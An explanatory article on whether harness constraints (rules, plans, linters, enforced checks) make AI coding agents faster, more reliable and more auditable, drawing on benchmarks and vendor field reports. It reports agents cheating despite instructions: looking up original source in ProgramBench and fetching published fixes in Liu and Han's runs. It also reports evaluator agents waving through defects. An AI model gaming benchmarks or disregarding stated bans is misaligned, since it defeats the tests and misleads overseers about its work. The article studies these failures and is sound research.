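# Do constraints on AI coding agents make engineering faster, better and easier to audit?

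## What a harness is and how its effects are measured

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and reports when it has finished. The language model only turns text into more text. The rest of the agent is ordinary software, which engineers call the harness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in its documentation that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode are other well-known harnesses.

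A harness gives a model tools and constraints. A constraint is any part of the harness that limits what the agent may do, the order in which it may do it, or what counts as finished. Examples are a rule in a text file, a read-only folder, and a test suite that must pass. Engineers disagree about how many constraints an agent needs. Some say tight constraints make agents fast and reliable. Others think capable models need few of them, and a third group counts only the constraints that an agent cannot bypass.

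*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces the word from the tack of a draught horse to the test harness, a set of scripts that run a piece of code under controlled conditions, and then to programs that grade models on sets of tasks. The grading sense is still in use, so "the SWE-bench harness" means a program that scores agents, not part of an agent. De Macedo defines an agent harness by four conditions: a loop in which the model acts and observes the result, tools that reach an outside environment, active management of the text the model sees, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. A cap on the number of steps meets the last condition. By this definition, every agent harness constrains its model to some degree, and the dispute is over how much and by what means.

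### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI works, and other coding agents work in much the same way. A user types a request, such as to add a diagram to a README file. The harness then builds a prompt from that request, standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of which folders are writable and when to ask for permission, any instructions the user or project has stored, and the current working directory.

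The model responds to the prompt with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments (for example, the shell tool and a command to print the README). The model cannot carry out the call itself, so the harness does, then appends the call and its output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times, and it stops when the model produces a message with no tool call.

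A harness can apply constraints at each step. It can put rules into the prompt or leave a tool off the list. It can refuse a tool call, confine the command to a sandbox, or wait for a person to approve it before it runs. It can add error messages from a linter, a program that flags suspect code, to the output before the model sees it, and it can reject the model's report that the task is done. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a model does not by itself determine which actions are permitted, where state is stored or how anyone validates the result. A constraint may not cover every tool. The Codex sandbox, for example, applies to Codex's own shell tool, but tools that a user connects from outside have to supply their own guardrails.

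Constraints can also make an agent more expensive to run. The prompt grows with every cycle, so model providers use caching to reduce the expense. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last one, they reuse the earlier computation, and the computation needed for a conversation grows linearly instead of quadratically. Changing the tool list midway breaks the match, so a harness that offers one set of tools for planning and another for editing can reuse less computation when it switches. When the prompt nears the model's input limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step known as compaction.

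### One bug, two harnesses

Django, a Python web framework, once accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Its two username validator classes, one for ASCII and one for Unicode, checked names against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix is to replace `$` with `\Z` in both classes. Two imagined runs, combining features of real harnesses, show what constraints change.

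The first run uses mini-SWE-agent, the smallest of the eleven harnesses whose source code *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is a shell. The model receives the bug report, searches for the validator, prints the file, uses a one-line command to replace the pattern and declares the job finished. The harness executes each command and appends the output. Its only control is to stop the run if the model exceeds a limit on cost, steps or time, or keeps sending malformed replies. The model can run Django's tests through the shell, but the harness doesn't require it to, so the model could correct the ASCII class, overlook the Unicode one and still declare the job finished.

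The second run starts with a plan. In the plan mode of Mistral Vibe, a harness from the French company Mistral, the agent can write only to the plan file until the user approves the plan. A reviewer who sees only one class in the plan can object before any code has changed. The agent then makes its edit through a typed tool, with separate fields for the file, the old text and the new text. The harness can reject an edit whose old text does not occur in the file, whereas a mistyped shell command may change nothing and give no warning. The linter runs next. Aider, an older open-source harness, runs a syntax check, a compile check and a linter after the model's edits, and sends any errors back to the model with the surrounding code, for up to three rounds by default. The tests follow. If the agent tries to give a final answer after changing code without fresh evidence that it works, Hermes,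 from Nous Research, makes it do another round of work. Finally, a person reads the change and approves it.

Both runs may end in the same two-line fix. The second uses more model calls and more tokens (the word fragments providers use to meter text), and it waits twice for a person. It also leaves a record of the plan, test results and two approvals. If the first run would have caught both classes anyway, that record is the only benefit of the extra calls, tokens and waiting. If it would not have, the tests help only if one of them covers Unicode names.

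### Kinds of constraint

The most widely used vocabulary comes from *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026), which divides controls into guides and sensors. Guides act before the agent does and raise the odds of a good first attempt. Sensors act afterwards and give the agent feedback it can use to correct itself. An agent with only sensors keeps making the same mistakes, and if it has only guides, nobody finds out whether the rules worked. Böckeler also distinguishes computational controls from inferential ones. Computational controls are ordinary software, which is fast and gives the same answer each time. Inferential controls use a model to interpret text, which makes them slower, more expensive and less predictable but lets them assess meaning.

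| | Ordinary software does the work | A model does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Guide, before the agent acts | setup scripts, tools for automatic code rewriting | coding conventions in a rules file, how-to documents |
| Sensor, after the agent acts | tests, linters, type checkers, checks on module boundaries | code review by a second agent, a model as judge |

A rules file is a text file that a team keeps in its code repository to give agents instructions, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

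Böckeler compared these controls with a personal list of ways coding agents fail. Ordinary software reliably finds duplicate code, excessive complexity, missing tests and breaches of the intended architecture. Models catch some problems that need judgment, such as redundant tests or brute-force fixes. Neither reliably catches a misdiagnosed bug, an unnecessary feature or a misunderstood instruction, and no sensor can establish correctness if the human never specified what they wanted. This is a practitioner's assessment, not a measurement, but it is a reason to expect constraints to improve tidiness more than correctness.

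Constraints also come in three modes, which differ in whether the agent can ignore them. A written rule is a text instruction that the model may or may not follow. An up-front specification fixes what to build before the agent starts. In spec-driven development, the agent works from approved specifications, plans and task lists instead of a chat. An enforced check is a control that runs in software outside the model, and the agent cannot skip or edit it.

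The same linter can be a written rule or an enforced check. It is a written rule if a rules file tells the agent to run it before finishing. It is an enforced check if the harness runs it after every edit and doesn't let the agent finish while errors remain, provided the agent cannot change the linter's settings. Claude Code does this with hooks, which are commands that run at set points in the agent's work. According to Anthropic, hooks ensure that an action always happens "rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run" it. Some hooks use a model to make the decision, so the verdict is less predictable even if the check always runs. Specifications can also be either kind of constraint. A plan requested only in the prompt is a written rule, while Mistral Vibe's plan mode blocks edits until someone approves.

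*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the infrastructure that a system provides from the code that an agent writes for its own use during a task, including regression tests. A test that the agent wrote and can rewrite gives it useful feedback but is not an enforced check.

A written rule may restrain agents in one setting and fail in another. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. In one variant, they had internet access and an instruction not to cheat. A panel of nine model judges flagged cheating on 20 to 36% of tasks for three of the four models, mostly for looking up the original source. The judges disagreed with one another on 40 to 57% of those models' tasks, so the rates are rough. Yang and colleagues concluded that the benchmark should block internet access altogether.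 The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, another benchmark, also allow internet access and tell agents not to look for solutions, but they call the instruction "surprisingly effective".

### Product harness and project harness

Böckeler describes three concentric circles, with the model at the center. Around it is the product harness, which the agent's builders ship, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI or mini-SWE-agent. The outer circle is the project harness, which consists of the rules, tests, linters and approval steps that a team using the agent sets up for its own code.

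Most claims about harnesses concern the project harness, but most experiments vary the product harness, because products are easy to swap and benchmark tasks come from other people's repositories. Böckeler makes a typical claim, that a good outer harness should reduce the toil of review, raise quality and waste fewer tokens. Evidence about products only partly applies to such claims. Claude Code has 43 typed tools and mini-SWE-agent has one, and the two also differ in memory, permissions and much else, so a gap between their scores can't show how much a linter helps. Often the model changes as well. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI passed 34.4% of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 33.8%, and the OpenAI pair cost about 40% less. It is impossible to tell from those figures how much of the saving came from the model and how much from the harness.

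### Benchmarks and pass rates

The most common measure of correctness is the pass rate, the share of tasks for which the agent's result passes the task's tests. The pass rate varies somewhat when the same model repeats the same tasks in the same harness, so a small difference between harnesses may be due to chance. Most of the figures come from four benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the code, and hidden tests check that the problem is fixed and that nothing else broke. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, and every leading model it examined could reproduce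 parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. The username bug is one of the 500 tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced its fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task number. A plan or a linter adds little when a model can reproduce the fix from memory, so a finding of no effect on this benchmark is weak evidence that constraints don't help.

SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks that are similar but harder, in four languages according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for Verified but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests reject correct work, and others let incomplete fixes through.

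Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. Each task has an instruction, a container to work in, a test suite and a reference solution, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes for version 2.0. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists 89 tasks in version 2.1, 74 new ones in 3.0 and 66 in 4.0, which came out in August 2026. The same agent can score very differently on different versions. Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on 3.0.

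ProgramBench (Yang et al.) has 200 tasks. In each, the agent gets a finished program and its documentation, and has to write source code that matches the program's behavior under hidden tests. In May 2026, none of nine models passed every test on any task. Stronger models now exist, but the benchmark is still useful for studying constraints because it leaves every architectural decision to the agent.

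### Time, cost and the record

Tokens are the simplest measure of effort, but they do not reliably show how many actions an agent took. In the Terminal-Bench 3.0 results, GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions than Fable 5 but used about half as many tokens. Elapsed time runs from the request to the agent's final message and includes the time tests and other commands take. When a benchmark has a tight time limit, slow checks can lower a harness's pass rate because it runs out of time on tasks it would otherwise have solved. Terminal-Bench 4.0 reduced this problem by giving every task eight hours.

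Cost per solved task is the mean cost of an attempt divided by the pass rate. A constraint that lifts the pass rate from 50% to 60% lowers this figure only if it adds less than a fifth to the cost of an attempt. Comparing models by cost per attempt alone can be misleading. On ProgramBench, counting a task as solved when the program passed 95% of the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $3.81 an attempt and succeeded 3% of the time, or about $127 per success. GPT 5.4 cost $0.33 an attempt but never succeeded, so its cost per success can't be calculated. At low pass rates, one more success can change the figure substantially. Opus's 3% was six programs, and a seventh would have cut its cost per success by about 14%. A team at work also has to pay someone to identify failed attempts, which a benchmark's hidden tests do for free.

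Delivery time is the time between starting a piece of work and releasing the change to users. The agent's run is only part of this, because review, integration, slower checks and any rework come afterwards. An agent that finishes in half the time may therefore shorten delivery by much less than half, or lengthen it if reviewers have more to read.

Auditability is how far a third party can later establish what an agent did, on whose authority and whether it was allowed. The evidence is the trace, the record of the agent's messages, tool calls, results and file changes. Harnesses differ in what they keep. OpenHands, an open-source harness, appends every event to a permanent log and strips out passwords and other secrets. Codex carries part of the model's memory across a compaction in an encrypted entry, as Bolin explains, so someone reading that entry cannot see everything the model worked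 from afterwards. Benchmark scores do not measure auditability, since an agent can leave a complete trace or almost none whether or not it passes the tests.

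## The case for tight constraints

The argument for tight constraints starts with the effort of correcting an agent by hand. Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, first tried to code with a chatbot and had to keep telling it that it was wrong. An agent that could check its work usually fixed its own mistakes. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Hashimoto (2026) made this into a rule he calls harness engineering, in which the engineer responds to each mistake by building a solution "such that the agent never makes that mistake again."

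The solution can be a line in a rules file. Each line in Ghostty's AGENTS.md targets a particular bad behavior, and Hashimoto says the file almost completely stopped them. The solution can also be a tool, such as a script that takes screenshots or runs only the relevant tests. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* lists similar fixes. If an agent runs a destructive command, the team adds a hook that blocks such commands. If an agent keeps declaring broken code finished, the team adds a type checker to its loop.

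Hashimoto offers all this as personal experience. The essay's only comparison comes from an earlier stage, when Hashimoto did every piece of work twice, first by hand and then with an agent, and came to feel that the agent was neither slower nor faster. Hashimoto didn't repeat the comparison after starting on the harness.

In OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, Ryan Lopopolo (2026), an engineer at the company, argues for putting many of the constraints in place before mistakes happen. He observes that companies usually put off strict architectural rules until they have hundreds of engineers. He says a team working through agents needs them early, because "the constraints are what allows speed without decay or architectural drift." A rule that feels pedantic to a person applies everywhere at once when software enforces it on agents.

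Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks is more concerned with trust. In a February 2026 memo on OpenAI's post, Böckeler concluded that "increasing trust and reliability required constraining the solution space." To maintain large amounts of AI-written code, teams would have to adopt fixed patterns and enforced boundaries. They would give up some of the flexibility assumed in much of the early enthusiasm, which was that a model could write in any language and style and sort out the details. Böckeler argues in a later article that human developers remember why a convention exists, dislike a 300-line function on sight and know that their name is on the change. An agent has none of this, so the team has to build as much of it as possible into the harness.

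### How a constraint could save time

Suppose a team wants short functions and an agent writes one of 120 lines. Without an automatic check, the code waits until a reviewer notices the problem and comments on it. Someone then sends the agent back to fix it, and the reviewer reads the new version. If a linter checks the code as the agent works, the agent gets a warning seconds after writing the function, while the task is still in its prompt, and fixes the function before the reviewer sees it.

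The wording of a linter's messages matters. In an interview with SE Radio, a software engineering podcast, Böckeler described replacing the standard message about long functions with a warning that the length might be a sign of trouble and a request to consider splitting the function. If the agent judged the length acceptable, it could raise the limit for that one function. Böckeler could then review the list of exceptions instead of all the code. Human teams often ignore linters because they produce too many messages, but an agent can work through every one. The check is only partly enforced, because the linter always runs but the agent can change the limit.

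Such a check speeds up work only if it takes less time than the human correction it replaces. A false alarm uses tokens and may prompt a pointless rewrite, and fixing a fault that no reviewer would have mentioned saves no review time. Böckeler found that complexity checks fired often even with powerful models, so there was plenty to catch, but the number of alarms doesn't show how much review time they saved.

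Constraints can be introduced after the agent has started writing code. In a 2026 conference talk, Lopopolo recommended letting the agent explore a prototype of an interface first. Linters and tests then impose the structural requirements, and the agent breaks its components into smaller ones before it submits the change.

The second mechanism works across tasks. Agents copy the patterns they find in a codebase, including the bad ones, so one careless shortcut can be repeated many times. A uniform codebase gives them fewer bad examples to copy. Böckeler argues that agents need much the same things as people do to change code safely, and so disagrees with developers who say messy code no longer matters if only agents will read it. For example, both agents and people can easily break a tangled logical condition when they change it.

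### OpenAI's five-month experiment

The most ambitious field report comes from Lopopolo's team. In late August 2025, the team started building an internal product in an empty repository, under the rule that no human would write any code. Codex wrote the application, tests, documentation and internal tools. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to the main code). The team grew from three engineers to seven and averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Hundreds of OpenAI employees used the product. The team estimates that building it took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand.

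Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on an underspecified environment. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and had Codex build that. This led to strict rules about the application's structure. Each business area has the same fixed layers, from data types up to the user interface, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Shared services such as login and logging enter through a single interface. Custom linters and structural tests, which check how modules depend on each other, reject code that breaks these rules. Other linters limit file size and enforce naming rules. Codex wrote the linters, and their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the fault.

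Within those limits the agents had a lot of freedom. For instance, they had to validate data where it entered the system but could choose how. The team also let most changes through with few blocking checks. Human review was optional, agents often merged their own pull requests, and the team often reran intermittently failing tests later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo reasons that with so much output, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." The experiment therefore supports strict rules about structure more than strict approval requirements.

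The constraints alone didn't keep the code clean. The engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, removing what they called "AI slop". They then wrote their preferences into the repository as mechanical rules, such as using shared packages instead of one-off helper functions. Background agents now look for violations and open small clean-up pull requests, most of which take a person under a minute to review. This is the closest the post comes to a before-and-after measurement, but it leaves out how much time clean-up takes now.

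Nobody built the same product by hand, or with agents and no linters, so the experiment can't show what the constraints contributed. The tenfold speed-up is the team's own estimate. The number of lines is a poor measure of value, partly because it includes documentation and pieces of public libraries that agents sometimes rewrote instead of importing. Throughput per engineer rose as the team grew, but OpenAI's models were also improving. The first code came from GPT-5, and by February 2026 GPT-5.2-Codex was available.

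Böckeler pointed out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing AI can maintain code. Böckeler also noted that the measures in the post mostly protect internal quality, and found little about verifying that the product does what it should. The post does describe agents that reproduce a bug, fix it and record a video of the working result, but it gives no defect rate. Lopopolo says nobody yet knows how coherent such a codebase will remain over years, and warns against expecting the same results without a similar investment.

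The product was also new. Böckeler expects older systems to be harder, because a team that turns on strict analysis for old code may get more alerts than it can handle, and writes that "the harness is most needed where it is hardest to build." Orbital's *Grading Ourselves Against the Harness Engineering Playbook* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on an older codebase, where merged pull requests per contributor rose from about three a week in May 2026 to six or seven by July. On a newer codebase built around the harness, the figure was about three times higher but volatile, with fewer people doing more varied work.

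Orbital controls approval more tightly than OpenAI did. Software checks every push to an agent's pull request for changes to forbidden files, revision rounds are limited, and only humans merge. No group at Orbital worked without the harness over the same months, so better models or growing experience could explain part of the rise. Pull requests also vary in size, and their number goes up if agents split the same work into smaller pieces. Orbital says it accepts changes by the same standard as before, although agents now do most of the reviewing.

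### LangChain's gain with a fixed model

*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the harness. The agent used GPT-5.2-Codex both times, and the gain equals about twelve of the 89 tasks. The team had agents read the traces of failed runs, grouped the errors and changed the harness to address them. In the most common failure, the agent wrote a solution, reread it, decided that it looked fine and stopped.

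| Change | What the harness does | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Working method | The prompt tells the model to plan, build, run tests, compare the result with the task and fix errors | Written rule |
| Checklist before finishing | Software stops the agent as it tries to finish and reminds it to verify its work | Software-triggered reminder |
| Loop detection | Software counts edits to each file and suggests a new approach after too many | Software-triggered advice |
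| Map of the environment | The agent starts with a list of folders and installed tools | Information |
| Time warnings | The agent gets warnings about its time budget | Information |
| Reasoning budget | The model reasons most while planning and verifying, and less while building | Compute setting |

Several of these changes aren't constraints. Even the checklist, which comes closest to an enforced check, can make the agent keep working but can't make it test properly. The result is good evidence that the software around a model matters, but weaker evidence that restricting the model helps.

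Trivedy gives separate scores only for the reasoning budget. The agent scored 53.9% at the highest setting throughout, because it kept running out of time, and 63.6% one setting lower. If both runs included the other harness improvements, as the order of the post suggests, using the highest setting would have cancelled nearly the whole gain. Trivedy doesn't give the reasoning setting for the original 52.8% run, so readers can't work out how much the other changes added.

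A convincing test would add the changes one at a time and repeat each run. The 66.5% score is presumably an average over several runs, since it doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 89 tasks, but Trivedy doesn't report how many runs there were or how much they varied. The test would also need new tasks. LangChain found the agent's failures and measured the improvement on the same benchmark, so some changes may help little on other tasks. Trivedy acknowledges the risk of overfitting, says that strict time limits are rare in real coding, and expects guardrails such as loop detection to become unnecessary as models improve.

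A later paper, *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), compared deepagents, the framework behind LangChain's agent, with the model vendors' own harnesses on 80 unpublished tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8, deepagents solved 50.0% and Anthropic's harness 48.8%. With GPT-5.5, deepagents solved 54.4% and OpenAI's harness 55.6%. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the margins of error allow for a gap of several points either way. Arjmandi compared whole products and didn't test the changes in the table, so LangChain's gain may still be real. But the study does not support the common assumption that models solve more tasks in harnesses their vendors have tuned for them.

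### Anthropic's application harness

Anthropic published a direct comparison in March 2026, of an agent working alone and the same model inside an elaborate harness. Both had to build a program for making retro video games from a one-sentence request, using Claude Opus 4.5. *Harness design for long-running application development* gives these figures:

| | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
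| Agent alone | 20 minutes | $9 | Editors opened, but characters in the game did not respond to input |
| Full harness | 6 hours | $200 | Playable game with rough physics and at least one impassable wall |

The harness split the work among three agents. A planner turned the sentence into a specification with 16 features, divided into ten stages, called sprints. A generator wrote the code. An evaluator used the running program in a browser, as a user would, and scored it. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. The agreement for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator got a list of faults.

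One fault was in a tool that should have filled a rectangle with tiles but placed them only at the two corners where the user started and stopped dragging. Another was that the server read the word "reorder" in a web address as an animation frame number and returned an error. A generator can easily miss such faults when it grades its own work, because agents tend to praise their own output.

A separate evaluator didn't solve that problem at first. In early runs, it found real defects but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The $200 cost excludes the several rounds Anthropic's author spent reading the evaluator's logs and rewriting its instructions before its grades seemed reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in deeply nested features.

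The comparison consists of one run on each side, and the person who built the harness judged both results. The harness took 18 times as long as the lone agent and cost 22 times as much. Anthropic didn't test what the lone agent could do with $200, or after a person told it that the characters didn't move. The two also built to different specifications, since the planner had added features that the lone agent never attempted. The experiment does show that a program can look finished when its central function is broken, and that an evaluator that uses the program can find such faults.

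The author then tried to simplify the harness. A radical first cut lost the original performance and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so the author began removing one part at a time. After Anthropic released Opus 4.6, a stronger model, the author dropped the sprints and had the evaluator test the program after a full build instead of after each sprint. The author kept the planner because the generator built a simpler application without it. An older harness had also restarted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a clean prompt and handover notes, because that model tended to wrap up early as it approached its input limit. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, so the author had already removed the restarts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the same case to warn that a harness's assumptions about a model "can go stale as models improve."

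With Opus 4.6, the simplified harness built a music production program in 3 hours 50 minutes for $124.70. The evaluator's three rounds took 25 minutes and cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. The two rounds of building that followed its criticism cost another $42.77, so most of the extra expense in this run came from repairs rather than checking. The repairs addressed substantial problems. After the first build, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and after the second, the record button still captured no sound.

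Anthropic doesn't report a run in which the newer model built the music program without the harness, so we can't tell how much the harness helped that model. It also gives no scores for removing individual parts of the harness, and it dropped the sprints at the same time as it changed models. The author concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone, and is unnecessary overhead otherwise.

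### How little practitioners measure

Few other reports give any figures. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, by Zaninotto (2026) of the French software company Marmelab, covers 246 open-source repositories and 57 publications on harnesses for software development. Zaninotto calls one test "about the only thing anyone has properly measured." In it, the same model attempted the same 25 tasks in eight harnesses and solved between 68% and 88% of them, depending on the harness.

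Even that test is small, and it compared complete harnesses rather than single constraints. The best harness solved 22 tasks and the worst 17, but chance alone would produce some spread among eight harnesses. Zaninotto's verdict is too sweeping when applied to research, since Arjmandi's larger comparison had appeared two weeks earlier, but it fits what practitioners publish. Companies may also run private tests that a survey of public material would miss.

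The lack of measurement hasn't slowed adoption. The two most popular repositories in the survey, superpowers and ECC, are both collections of add-ons less than a year old. Each has more than 250,000 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. Stars show that developers are interested in a harness, but not that it improves their work.

Lopopolo now asks for better evidence, and in July 2026 published twelve principles and three playbooks for building harnesses. As Orbital summarizes the method, a team should record a baseline, make the smallest possible change and rerun the same tasks under identical conditions. It should also check whether the agent ever used the new instruction or tool, and remove whatever doesn't help. Orbital graded itself against the principles and found that it could measure how many tokens each commit used, but not how much human attention it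 took. Orbital still relies on judgment when it adds instructions and tools to its harness, without recording a baseline or rerunning tasks.

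## The case for leaving capable models mostly free

Hashimoto's method adds something to the harness after every mistake, while Anthropic's engineers also recommend removing things. They reason that most parts of a harness exist because a model once failed at something. When a newer model no longer fails that way, the part still uses time and tokens, and it may keep the model from working in a better way. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls such parts "dead weight" and tells teams to keep asking "what can I stop doing?"

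For example, a harness normally feeds every tool result to the model in full. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 write code that filtered the results first, its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Newer models also make better use of such freedom. When models were allowed to summarize their own history on the same test, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. These are the vendor's own figures, and they measure web research, not coding. Letting the model filter results also gave it a new ability, so the gain from filtering didn't come only from removing a restriction.

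Anthropic would keep some constraints however good the model is. If an agent does everything through a shell, the harness gets only a string of text for each action. A call to a dedicated tool has named fields, so the harness can check it, log it or hold it for a person's approval. Anthropic recommends such tools for actions that are hard to reverse, such as calls to outside services. A more capable model doesn't make these constraints obsolete, because they govern what the agent is allowed to do rather than what it is able to do.

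Anthropic's application harness followed a similar principle. Its planner specified what to build but avoided detailed technical instructions, because Anthropic feared that a mistake in them would spread into the code. The agents had to meet the specification but could choose how to do so.

### Small harnesses

Mini-SWE-agent is the usual example of a small harness that works. Barbaste and colleagues cite a reported pass rate of over 74% for it on SWE-bench Verified, and 69.1% for the far larger Codex CLI. This shows that a capable model can fix most of the benchmark's bugs with very little software around it. It doesn't show that the small harness is better, because the two figures come from different models and runs. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that large harnesses exist mainly because users need safety, reliability and a fit with their workflow, not because models need help to finish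 tasks.

Another harness in their study, pi, has a minimal core and leaves most other features to extensions. Its developers deliberately left out MCP, a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

Vendors have also been moving rules about the agent's behavior from prompt text to configuration, according to Barbaste and colleagues, who compared the source code of eight harnesses in April and July 2026. They are still rules, though, and software may now enforce them. The change is therefore at least as consistent with the view that only enforced checks count as with the view that models need fewer constraints.

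### Seven models in three harnesses

If capable models need little from a harness, switching between a large harness and a small one should barely change their pass rates. Several studies found large differences instead. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, the pass rates of five harnesses running the same model differed by up to 27.4 percentage points. But one of the five scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so part of the gap reflected how well each harness was connected. Most such studies also ran each combination of model and harness only once, so it is unclear how much two runs of the same harness would have differed.

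In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated many of the runs unchanged as a baseline for comparison. All seven models attempted a hard set, the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators expected to take a person at least an hour. Four models also attempted a larger set of 447 other tasks from the same benchmark, 445 of which could be scored.

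The first table gives the number of tasks solved in the hard set. Several numbers in a cell are separate runs.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
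| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode each came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, the largest gap between two harnesses was 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some gaps disappeared on a rerun. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent beat OpenCode by five tasks in the first run, but all three harnesses solved 24 tasks in the second.

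The larger set allows firmer conclusions. These are the pass rates in percent:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5, 70.3 | 66.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1 | 93.4 | 95.1 |

The comparison between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, the heaviest and lightest of the three harnesses, matters most here. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every model call, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Averaged over the four models, their pass rates differed by 0.2 points, and the 90% interval rules out an average gap of more than 2 points either way. The data are less precise for single models, where Liu and Han could rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons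 between two harnesses. Even 5 points would be about 22 of the 445 tasks, so the choice of harness could still make a difference that matters to a team.

Liu and Han also counted the tasks whose outcome changed between two runs, from pass to fail or the reverse. On the hard set, a rerun changed 13% of outcomes at the median. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. Pass rates move less because most of the changes cancel out.

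The two figures of 13% don't prove that harnesses have no effect. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, a switch or a rerun changed the outcome of roughly 30 tasks, so a harness that reliably solved nine more tasks, a gain of 2 points, could easily go unnoticed. Liu and Han therefore checked whether harnesses kept winning the same tasks. They compared pairs of harnesses running the two Qwen models and found 12 cases where exactly one harness solved the task in each of the two runs. It was the same harness both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7, which is about what chance would produce.

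The results for Claude Opus 5.5 are the most relevant to the claim about capable models. The model had the same outcome in all three harnesses on 373 of 391 tasks, as the claim predicts. But it solved 358 of these in every harness, some perhaps from memory, so no harness had much room to improve on the others. Liu and Han found no clear differences between harnesses on two other benchmarks, one for spreadsheets and one for data analysis, but they tested only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on them.

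Costs varied more than pass rates. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash.

The study itself also depended on a strict constraint. In early runs, the prompt banned web access but the network allowed it, and 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts (312 of 439) fetched the published fix from GitHub. Nearly all of these then edited a file. Attempts that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. The Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. Liu and Han discarded all the pass rates from these runs and blocked web access at the network level. The agents were still free to fix the bugs as they liked, but without the enforced ban their scores would have meant little.

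### The two large exceptions

With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed Claude Code by 8 points and mini-SWE-agent by 9. The likely cause is how OpenCode handles the limit on the length of a single model response. When the model reached the limit, Claude Code almost always prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, usually before the agent had changed any files, and 33 of those failed.

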